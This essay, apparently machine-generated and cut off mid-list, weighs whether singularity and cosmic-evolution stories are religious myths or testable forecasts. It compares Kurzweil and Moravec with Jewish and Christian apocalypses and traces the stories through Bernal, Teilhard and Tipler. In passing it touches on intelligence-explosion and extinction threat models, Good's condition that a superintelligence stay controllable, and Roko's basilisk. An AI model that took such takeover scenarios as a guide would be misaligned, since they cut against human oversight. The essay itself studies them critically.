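# The AI singularity and cosmic evolution: secular myths or forecasts?

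## What are these stories, and what would make them myths or forecasts?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes technological change so fast that life becomes fundamentally different. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued for versions of the idea since the 1950s. Some authors go further and treat thinking machines as the next stage in the evolution of life, or even of the universe. Scholars of religion and critics of the technology industry reply that this is religion in secular form, with an end of the age and an escape from death. People who expect a singularity tend to answer that they are making predictions about computers, and that time will show whether they are right.

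Whether these two camps contradict each other depends on what they mean by "myth" and "forecast", and on which of several quite different claims they are discussing.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next one faster or larger. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

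Good had already described machines designing better machines in a 1959 IBM lecture, which Stafforini quotes on his website. He left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The abstract of his 1965 paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it ends with the guess that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". That line was probably a joke, but it strongly suits the reading of critics who see religion in the singularity.

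In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He proposed calling this event the Singularity. He noted that John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, when, by Stanislaw Ulam's account, he talked of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He saw four ways to create it: computers that become intelligent, networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to machines, and improvements to human biology. Because the first three depend largely on hardware,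 he based his date on its steady improvement. He also quoted Good's argument, including Good's estimate that a machine with superhuman intelligence was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

Most people who have heard of the singularity have heard of Ray Kurzweil's version. Kurzweil, an American inventor and best-selling author, predicts dates by extending exponential trends in computing and other technologies into the future. LessWrong, an online forum with a large reference section on AI, gives his date for the singularity as 2045. He expects people to join the machines. In *From Here to Banality*, the communication scholar Vincent Mosco (2002) quotes Kurzweil's prediction, from a 1999 book, that people will move their minds into software, after which life expectancy will no longer be a useful term for intelligent beings.

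### Three claims that share a word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

Kurzweil's school, known as accelerating change, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next decades to bring only as much change as the last ones will underestimate it. In the strong form of this view, the change follows smooth curves, and a careful observer can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

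Vinge's school, the event horizon, concerns a limit to prediction. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Once something smarter takes over that work, the school holds, the future becomes far stranger than new gadgets alone could make it. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as they would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

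Another of these stories is the intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong version compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is a fixed number *k*, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. When *k* is below 1, the process dies out, after a total of 2 improvements if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until it reaches a physical limit. A person can therefore accept that the loop exists and still expect it to die out, if they think *k* is below 1.

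Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. An event horizon would make 2099 impossible to describe, and an intelligence explosion would make progress faster than Moore's law predicts.

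None of the three needs the others, and it is easy to imagine worlds that contain just one.

- Technology accelerates for another century, but nobody builds a mind smarter than a person. Vinge considered this case and expected from it "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".
- After decades of slow progress a laboratory builds one superhuman mind, and the next step up turns out to be too hard even for that mind. There has been no acceleration and there is no explosion. People still cannot foresee what it will decide.
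- Progress looks flat until one discovery lets AI systems do AI research, and then it runs away. Nobody who was fitting curves saw the date coming. Yet outsiders can predict some things about what follows, in the way that a weak chess player who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still bet on Deep Blue to win.

Kurzweil's and Good's arguments need to be tested separately. A slowdown in Kurzweil's exponential trends would not refute Good's argument that machines could design better machines, and the trends may continue even if that feedback loop turns out to be weak.

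Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". He blamed careless readers for a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism", the view that some crazy nerds think some huge nerd thing is going to happen, so it must be geek religion. He has a point about the readers, but Vinge's essay had already combined the ideas. Vinge uses a hardware curve to estimate the date, a runaway process to explain the speed, and an "opaque wall across the future" to describe what comes after. These ideas are compatible as long as the curve isn't extended past the wall, so readers had some basis for treating the singularity as a single doctrine.

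The singularity also gets mixed up with the cosmic-evolution narrative, in which matter, life, mind and then machine intelligence are successive stages of one directed process. Mosco points to a forerunner in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who imagined a layer of thought forming around the globe and preparing an evolutionary leap. The claim that the process is directed separates this story from the three schools. Vinge also compared the coming change to the rise of humankind, but only in terms of speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would run such trials faster still. Whether or not that comparison holds, it doesn't depend on the universe having a direction.

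Transformative AI, a more modest idea, is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term doesn't imply superhuman minds, machines that improve themselves, or any limit on prediction. An economist could expect transformative AI within twenty years and reject all the other ideas in this section.

### Myths, living or dead

In ordinary speech, a myth is a widely held false belief. Scholars who write about technological myths mostly use the word in a different sense, and much of the dispute over the singularity comes from switching between the two.

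"Myths are not lies", wrote the British philosopher Mary Midgley in her essay *How Myths Work*. She used the word for an imaginative pattern, a network of powerful symbols that suggests a particular way of interpreting the world. Her example is the machine imagery that spread through European thought in the seventeenth century. People still picture living things as clockwork that they could make themselves and might remake to suit them better, and Midgley finds that picture in phrases such as "genetic engineering". Genetic engineering works all the same, so a myth in her sense can influence what people notice and aim for without being mistaken about any particular fact.

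In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of *The Myths We Live By*, the book that this essay introduces, calls her account of the word "myth" vague because she often treats myths as neutral conceptual schemes but at other times swaps the word for "ideology", without making clear when a neutral scheme has become a bad one. Critics who call the singularity a myth could make the same shift. They could easily show that it is a myth in the neutral sense, then write as if they had shown that it is one in the hostile sense.

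In the neutral sense, myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead". IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review of Mosco's book of that name on the Institute for the Future's blog, credits this remark to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Mosco cites. A living myth is one that people use to make sense of their lives. Mosco thought that the myths of cyberspace were very much alive in the 1990s and helped to drive the dot-com boom. The reviewer agrees with MacIntyre but thinks Mosco looked for living myths among pundits when he should have looked among the millions who used the idea of cyberspace to understand what they did online. The same question arises for the singularity, because a story that many people live by is a different kind of thing from one that only a few authors tell, even if the words are the same.

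Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, turn the remark into a rule of method. They borrow the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which is to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. They apply it to coverage of thinking machines in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* up to 1975, closely reading about a hundred articles from each magazine. Writers often described computers in words borrowed from brains and animals, treated current failures as future achievements, and argued with each other. Natale and Ballatore think the arguments helped the idea of the thinking machine, because every sceptic who attacked it gave it more space in print.

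Scholars who follow the symmetry rule set aside whether a belief is true in order to study how it spreads, so they cannot then present its falsehood as a finding. Ballatore and Natale state in a handbook chapter that "technological myth" does not mean a naive or bogus belief. A secular myth, then, is a non-religious story, true or false, from which people learn where they stand in history and what matters.

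### What a forecast needs

A forecast is a claim about the future that people can score, so it needs a date, a probability, and a test that people on both sides would accept. To be useful before that date, it also needs a mechanism, because without one nobody knows which news should raise or lower the probability.

Good's prediction qualifies fairly well as a forecast, because he gave a date, the end of the twentieth century, and a demanding test. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so the prediction failed. How badly it failed is hard to say, because "more probable than not" covers everything from just over 50% to near certainty. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If Good meant just over 50%, his score is about 0.25, which is what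 someone who always answers 50% would get. If he meant 95%, it is about 0.90.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's about the singularity for thirty years. Vinge responded by giving specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, though he gave no probability. He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain them, and there would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up.

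Vinge's account of a workshop in August 1992 shows how much the forecast date depended on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. A different minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, which leads to 2007. Closing the larger one takes about thirty-three doublings, or fifty years, which leads to 2042. Vinge's window, which has four years left, includes the first date but ends more than a decade before the second.

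Vinge defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", which leaves no models for forecasting what comes after it. He described the aftermath anyway, with human extinction as one possibility and, if people could somehow keep superhuman minds obedient, a universe "filled with benevolent gods" as another. He said he had only analogies to go on. Readers can check the essay's dated prediction once the date passes, but they can't check its descriptions of the aftermath that way.

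Later writers tried to keep the two apart. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) split the subject into separate claims. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it comes, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit them enormously. A reader can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others. Muehlhauser and Salamon also refused to tell detailed stories about the future, because a chain of probable steps can be improbable as a whole. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Adding detail makes a story more gripping but less likely to come true, which makes it harder to persuade and predict with the same text.

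The same sentence can be both myth and forecast. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, and that it would be "the last invention that man need make". The sentence has a date, a rough probability and a test, and his paper supplies the mechanism. It also places the reader near the end of the history of human invention, with one thing left to invent. One reader could check the prediction in 2001 and another could build a life around it, and neither would be misreading him. Readers of the second kind tend to lose his qualifications. The website organism.earth quotes the "last invention" line from Good's definition but omits the condition that the machine be docile.

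### Four charges in one

When critics say that the singularity is a religious story, they may mean any of four things:

1. Resemblance: the stories look religious.
2. Descent: the stories come from religion.
3. Function: the stories do for people what religion does.
4. Unreliability: the stories are therefore poor guides to the future.

The easiest claim to make is that these stories resemble religious ones. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* begins by likening Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. The only similarity it identifies there is that the writer finds both preposterous. A serious case has to compare the structure of the stories, as the religion scholar Robert Geraci does when he sets predictions about AI beside Jewish and Christian apocalyptic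 writing.

A story's likeness to a religious one does not prove that it descends from it. Two peoples can both tell of a great flood because both lived beside rivers. To show descent, a historian has to establish who read whom and what they took. For the cosmic-evolution narrative, the obvious place to start is Teilhard, who was a priest. Good's "deus ex machina" is much weaker evidence, because he could have borrowed the phrase without the doctrine.

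A story's function is what people do with it, whatever its source. Mosco calls myths living stories that help people cope with life's contradictions. In a later paper, *From the myth of cyberspace to the political economy of computer communication* (2005), he adds that myths also hide things, and borrows the French critic Roland Barthes's description of myth as "depoliticized speech". He argues that while people talked about the end of history, a handful of companies were buying up the communications industry. A prediction can comfort people and distract them just as well if it is correct.

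The charge of unreliability would matter most to someone deciding what to expect, and Mosco's history offers some evidence for it. At a banquet in 1858, the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph as a promoter of peace and harmony throughout the world. Marconi later said much the same about radio, as did the founder of RCA about television. Each generation seems to have forgotten the last one's promises. This record should lower anyone's confidence in a claim that a new machine will end war. It is less useful against the claim that a new machine will change a great deal, because Mosco also holds that electricity gained its greatest power by becoming routine, after the wonder had worn off. He also chose his cases to show a pattern of broken promises, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises are broken.

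Platt's jibe about thirty years of thirty-year predictions shows that a critic can argue that the forecasts are unreliable without mentioning religion. The word "therefore" in the fourth charge implies a stronger claim, that the religious features are themselves a reason for doubt. To support that claim, the critic also needs to show that predictions that look like religion, descend from it or serve the same function come true less often than other predictions. Comparing texts will not establish this, because it is a claim about how often predictions come true.

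## How closely do they match religious visions of the end?

In the best-known comparison, Robert Geraci likens popular books by AI researchers to Jewish and Christian apocalypses, texts in which God reveals a hidden plan for the world, often through an angel. These texts share a belief, called apocalypticism, that a corrupt present order will soon fall and a perfect one will replace it.

Geraci calls the modern counterpart "Apocalyptic AI". He finds it mainly in the work of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who argued from 1978 onwards that people would one day copy their minds into machines (uploading). His ancient sources include Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written in the decades after Roman troops destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE.

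### Four features and a two-stage ending

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) listed three marks of early apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) placed a fourth before these, a dualism that splits the universe in two.

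In 4 Ezra an angel tells Ezra that God has made "not one world but two". Evil has the upper hand in the present world, and the righteous will inherit the next. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide mind from body, valuing the mind and regarding the body as a hindrance to it. This is the loosest of the four matches, because the ancient division is moral, while Moravec and Kurzweil object to the brain's slowness. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book, notes that most apocalyptic believers objected to sinful bodies, not to bodies in general. The complaint that the body gets in the way of knowledge is closer to Plato's *Phaedo* than to 4 Ezra.

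The alienation is easier to see. Ezra tells the angel that it would be better never to have existed than to suffer without understanding why. Moravec's grievance is death, and above all the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" it brings (quoted in Geraci, 2010, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*). People learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. Geraci points out that even comfortable Jews felt alienated under Greek and Roman rule, because it cast doubt on their covenant with God, so Moravec's position as a well-paid roboticist doesn't rule out the comparison.

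The new world is the closest match. Revelation describes "a new heaven and a new earth", so the cosmos changes along with the human condition. Moravec expects robots to spread through space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expects the "dumb" matter of the universe to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", an idea that also belongs to the cosmic-evolution tradition.

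Paul and Kurzweil both describe a new world in which the person survives but the body that decays is replaced. Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the dead would rise imperishable. *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (Tirosh-Samuelson, 2012) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "software-based humans" will live on the Web, "projecting bodies whenever they need or want them". Because these humans can still have bodies of a sort, Kurzweil's vision is closer to Paul's than talk of escaping the flesh suggests.

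Both traditions also include the resurrection of the dead. In 2 Baruch, the earth returns the dead exactly as they were so that the living can recognise them, and the righteous later take on the splendour of angels. Moravec thinks future minds with enough computing power could simulate dead people so precisely that the simulations would be those people. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* how technology might bring back his own father.

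Whether this would count as salvation depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so an accurate copy is as good as the original. The usual objection is that a scanner might copy a brain without destroying it. Two people would then wake up with an equal claim to be the patient, and the one on the operating table would still expect to die. A defender can reply that both are continuations of the patient, and that survival doesn't require there to be only one. Even if that reply works, it helps less with people who have already died. Kurzweil's father left no brain scan, so a replica would have to be built from documents and other people's memories. It might convince everyone who knew him, but they would be comparing it with the same memories used to build it. The resurrection in 2 Baruch avoids this problem because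 God knows who each person was.

Geraci and Robinson also see a common order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and brings down the New Jerusalem. In 4 Ezra, the messiah reigns for four hundred years, then he and every other human being die, the world is silent for seven days, and a new one begins. Moravec likewise describes a pleasant interlude on earth, a "comfortable tribalism" which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, before people give up biological life for cyberspace. Geraci and Robinson say that the ancient scheme had an "obvious influence" on the modern one. The schemes are clearly similar, but the influence is less obvious, because an engineer has a mundane reason to expect two stages. Robots that can do people's work would probably arrive before robots that far surpass people.

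### Where the match breaks down

Moravec and Kurzweil base their predictions on graphs of computing power, whereas Ezra learns the future from an angel. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci grants that using graphs is more promising than trusting a vision in the night, but he doubts that they can support their conclusions.

A bigger difference is that Kurzweil's future has no judge. In Revelation, God judges the dead by their deeds, which are written down in books. The story builds to this scene because the faithful have suffered unjustly and somebody must put it right. In Kurzweil's future, a murderer who can pay for the scan lives as long as his victim's children do. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, does find a sorting of the saved from the damned, since only people with access to the technology would get in. But this would exclude people by price rather than by how they lived, and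 it would tend to favour the sort of people the ancient authors hoped to see punished.

A moral judge is an oddity in this literature, but one appeared in 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. The idea became famous as "Roko's basilisk", largely because the forum banned discussion of it.

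Predictions of human extinction do not fit the pattern. Thelot applies it to them anyway, naming Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes six steps: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot says both the Christian story and the AI story treat the cataclysm as inevitable and as necessary for paradise. But the catastrophe Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear would leave nobody alive to enter a utopia. They do think a well-made superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, as an alternative to the catastrophe. Thelot gets all six steps by combining the catastrophe that pessimists fear with the utopia that optimists expect.

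Geraci's own definitions support this objection. He calls Hollywood's disaster films eschatological, not apocalyptic. Eschatology is teaching about the last things, such as the end of history, judgement and salvation, and a story can contain an end without a new beginning. By that standard, a forecast of extinction is eschatological at most.

The writers also disagree about whether people can change the outcome. In the ancient apocalypses, God has fixed the ending. Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution the same role, since both consider the transition inevitable. People who warn of extinction usually say that it depends on what we do. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one. Thelot likewise writes that salvation now depends on a few technologists rather than on divine grace.

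The Bible does contain warnings whose outcome depends on what people do, but they appear in prophetic books rather than apocalypses. Jonah tells the city of Nineveh that it has forty days left, the people repent, and God spares them. Geraci himself separates prophetic oracles, such as Isaiah's, from proper apocalypses. Jonah's warning is the closest biblical parallel to the warnings about AI, if there is one. The distinction matters for writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten and wrote a book urging people to reduce it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens Ord's claims about AI to those of some evangelicals and contrasts them with the claims of climate scientists. But it also accepts that the danger is real and can be discussed without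 the religious story.

So the pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, apart from the judge. It also fits much of the work of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who suggests that the rise of superintelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics. It fits Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist, less well because he wants to add computers to human bodies rather than leave those bodies behind. David Levy, another author on Geraci's list, doesn't say clearly whether people will upload their minds. Good and Vinge don't fit the part about a promised kingdom, since each thought the outcome might be human extinction.

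People can also believe that machines could think without accepting the rest of the pattern. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed with Moravec and Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that another computer could in principle equal it, but almost all thought this was centuries away. Geraci takes the report as a sign of how far Apocalyptic AI had spread, but it also shows that engineers could accept Apocalyptic AI's premise about the brain while rejecting the ending it predicts.

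### Who read whom?

The historian David Noble made the boldest case for religious descent in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), arguing that Western technology has been a religious project for about a thousand years. In his account, the project began in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena treated the practical arts as part of humanity's original likeness to God. Eriugena thought people had lost sight of this likeness at the Fall but could partly recover it. Monks took up the idea, and the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore added a timetable by dividing history into three ages, with a spiritual age still to come. Noble followed the theme through Columbus and Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

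Bacon is one of his best cases. As O'Donnell (2016) explains, Bacon thought that humanity lost its innocence and its dominion over nature in the Fall, and that religion could begin to repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. Bacon, a major theorist of modern science, stated this religious purpose in his own words, which is far better evidence than a resemblance.

The religious influence is harder to trace after Bacon. Almost every educated European of his time wrote in Christian terms, so inventors would probably have described their work that way whether or not religion motivated it. A modern engineer could also have inherited Bacon's methods without his purpose. Geraci names Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction authors as influences on Moravec. In Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computers store its citizens and repeatedly bring them back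 to life. To trace Moravec's ideas back to Paul, a historian would also have to show where Clarke and the other writers got theirs.

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, makes a more careful claim about transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. She calls it a "secularist faith" because it recasts religious themes in secular form and looks to technology for salvation. She finds these themes in the strand that looks forward to immortality in computers, while the strand concerned with improving people now, for instance by drugs or gene therapy, seems to her straightforwardly secular.

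She has good evidence that the movement had a religious side from early on. Julian Huxley, the biologist she credits with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. He openly set out to design a faith for people who accepted evolution. She is less convincing when she says that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", because ritual is one of those measures and she says only that transhumanism will develop its own rituals eventually.

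She also likens Kurzweil to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted humanity to unite in using science to raise all the dead and govern the universe. Their views are very similar, but Tirosh-Samuelson concedes that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology, so the resemblance may not be due to influence. Fedorov did influence several leading figures in Russian space exploration, and the Russian Transhumanist Association adopted his view.

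Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson discusses, attributes such similarities to ambitions and longings that all human beings share. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, similarly calls transhumanism a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations". Gilgamesh sought a way to escape death long before Christianity. A shared fear of death explains the wish for immortality quite well, but it doesn't explain as easily why the wish comes together with a transformed cosmos, risen dead and a date within the reader's lifetime. That combination is the best evidence for a particular religious source. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. He thinks we can see in hindsight how the desire for it arose from the apocalyptic tradition, but such connections are easy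 to find after the fact.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

Two German philosophers had already argued over a broader question, whether the modern belief in progress comes from Christianity. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith traced that belief back from Marx and Hegel through Voltaire and Joachim to Augustine and the Bible, and concluded that it is Christian eschatology in secular form. He thought the Greeks saw events as moving in cycles, so the idea that all of history is heading towards a fulfilment must have come from Jewish and Christian hope.

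The philosopher Michael Zimmerman extends this line to Kurzweil. Hegel, who trained at a Lutheran seminary, described history as the process by which spirit comes to know itself through humanity. Kurzweil describes a universe that wakes up through human technology. Tirosh-Samuelson follows Zimmerman in calling Kurzweil's vision "deeply indebted" to Hegel, but her evidence for the debt is the parallel itself.

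Hans Blumenberg attacked Löwith's thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He compared a claim of secularisation to an accusation of theft, in which the accuser has to identify the stolen property, show that it first belonged to Christianity, and show that someone else took it. He thought the case against progress failed because in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extends into the future something already under way. He also found other sources for the idea of progress. Astronomers needed observations from many generations, so they came to see knowledge as growing beyond a single lifetime, and seventeenth-century writers argued over whether modern authors could surpass the ancients.

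These sources supported only a modest belief that some things improve. Blumenberg explained how it grew into a claim about history as a whole. Christianity had taught people to ask what history is for, and they kept asking after the Christian answer no longer convinced them. Thinkers stretched the idea of progress until it seemed to provide an answer. Blumenberg called this replacement of an old answer with a new one to the same question "reoccupation".

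Kurzweil fits Blumenberg's account better than Löwith's. Engineers' records of falling computing costs do not depend on Paul or on any apocalyptic text. But nobody could infer from those records that the universe's *destiny* is to be filled with intelligence. Kurzweil uses a curve to answer a question about the meaning of history. A follower of Löwith could reply that the singularity is the kind of break that Blumenberg said progress lacks, an event after which the old rules no longer hold. It does look like that from our side, but its supposed cause, machines designing better machines, lies within history.

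If Löwith is right, the idea of progress has included an expectation of fulfilment from the start. But if Blumenberg is right, someone can drop the question about destiny and keep the claim about computers, as Muehlhauser and Salamon tried to do.

### Japan as a comparison

If religion shapes how people imagine robots, people with a different religious background should imagine them differently. Geraci tests this with Japan. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects, so a machine needn't leave the material world to be holy. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often held ceremonies for the new machines and factory workers gave them flowers. In 1928 some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession. Tirosh-Samuelson, drawing on Geraci's research,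 adds that Japanese engineers embraced robots with human bodies while American engineers shied away from them.

Geraci qualifies this evidence. Journalists like to repeat the roboticist Masahiro Mori's claim that robots have the Buddha-nature, but in Mori's Buddhism the Buddha-nature includes everything, and he said we cannot be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Few if any Japanese people would call themselves Shintoists. Geraci also said in 2010 that the work on Japan needed far more data, and that nobody knew how Indian religions might affect robotics. He later wrote a book comparing India with the United States.

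The comparison is also flawed because it sets American bestsellers about the distant future against Japanese factory ceremonies, instead of Japanese stories about the distant future. Some of those stories seem to resemble the American ones. In Masamune Shirow's manga *The Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989, the heroine finally merges her mind with an intelligence that arose in computer networks. Japan and the United States also differ in their labour markets and industrial history, and with only two countries we can't separate the effect of religion from the effects of other differences. The example does support Geraci's more modest conclusion that a country can build advanced robots and tell different stories about them.

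### Ali's objection

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies race and computing, asks who is included when Geraci writes of "our" religious concerns. Ali objects that Geraci describes the hopes of a mostly white, male and Western group as if everyone shared them, and leaves out the history of race and colonialism that shaped those hopes. Geraci and Robinson published this critique in their own symposium and called it a "powerful remonstrance".

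The historical part of the objection is strong. Joachim of Fiore, who is central to Noble's argument, cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Columbus shared Joachim's expectations and hoped his voyages would help free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. If Apocalyptic AI does descend from this tradition, then its forerunners had already named their enemies, who were often real populations that Europeans fought or conquered. Geraci seems to have accepted this point, because he writes in the excerpt from his later book that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe, especially as Europeans engaged with Muslims.

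Ali goes further, suggesting that Europeans once ranked themselves as human and others as less than human, and that transhumanism now ranks those others as merely human and a mostly white elite as something more. He connects the urgency of the project to a fear among white people that they are losing their dominance. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) develops the argument and proposes opposing AI. Ali presents the fear as one cause among several, which makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. His most direct evidence is the group's make-up, but a group recruited largely from Western computer science would be mostly white and male whatever it believed about the end of the world.

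## Does evolution point towards AI?

Moravec and Kurzweil place their visions of the end within the cosmic-evolution narrative, a longer story that runs from the first atoms to thinking machines. Its vocabulary comes from biology and physics, so, unlike the Book of Revelation, it can sound like a scientific finding.

The idea that evolution points towards AI combines three claims: evolution has a direction, AI is its next step, and that step is therefore good or inevitable. Someone could accept that evolution has a direction but deny that AI is its next step, or accept both and still think people should resist that step.

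### From Bernal to Kurzweil

The Cambridge crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, gave one of the earliest full versions of the idea that evolution leads to machines in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined that people would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in their natural bodies, occupied with "dancing, poetry and love-making". Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, keep it alive with a mechanical blood supply, and connect it to new sense organs, such as ones that detect radio waves or X-rays. Brains wired together would form compound minds that could live indefinitely by replacing members who died. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells too. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", Bernal wrote, and he thought mechanical man was truer to the tradition of evolution.

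*The Man of the Future*, a newspaper review of the time, called the essay "briskly dogmatic". That is a little unfair, because Bernal gave his scheme only "about an even chance", though he set no date. He suggested that scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might become a separate species and leave for space. The rest might live on in a "human zoo", so well managed that they wouldn't notice. If there was no room for both, he thought the better organised beings would have to reduce the numbers of the others.

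Teilhard de Chardin wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, about a decade later. His superiors in the Church would not let him publish it, and it came out only in 1955, after his death. He argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Life had covered the earth with a biosphere, and people had added a layer of thought, the noosphere. As people multiplied and communicated, their minds would converge at an "Omega Point", which Teilhard identified with Christ. He believed that Omega already exists and attracts evolution towards itself. This is teleology in the full sense, because it explains a process by the goal it is supposed to move towards. Teilhard welcomed electronic computers in a 1947 essay, but as aids to human thought, and nothing in his scheme takes humanity's place.

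In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for the final state of the universe, which he called God. Tipler assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. By then, he argued, life will have spread everywhere and will be able to steer the collapse so that some directions are hotter than others. These temperature differences would supply energy without limit as the universe shrinks. Computers could therefore perform infinitely many steps in the finite time remaining, and the minds running on them would experience endless life. They would also have the power to re-create everyone who ever lived.

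Tipler's version of the story is the most openly theological, but it made some of the most testable predictions. He told readers that the universe had to be heading for collapse and that the Higgs boson, which nobody had yet detected, had to have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts. In 1998 astronomers reported that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and in 2012 physicists found the Higgs at about 125 gigaelectronvolts. Tipler has since argued that living beings could reverse the expansion.

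Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) relies on an analogy with the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first organisms stored their genetic information in clay crystals, and that DNA began as a helper and then took over. Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA in the same way. He argued that culture already passes on a great deal that genes do not, and that biology will no longer be essential once machines can maintain and improve themselves without people. He suggested that individuals who wanted to keep up could upload their minds. He compared the species as a whole to elderly parents whose children have left home, and expected it to "silently fade away". Cairns-Smith's clay organisms remain a hypothesis, so although they illustrate the takeover Moravec expected, they are a weak precedent for it.

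Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored:

1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: information in DNA.
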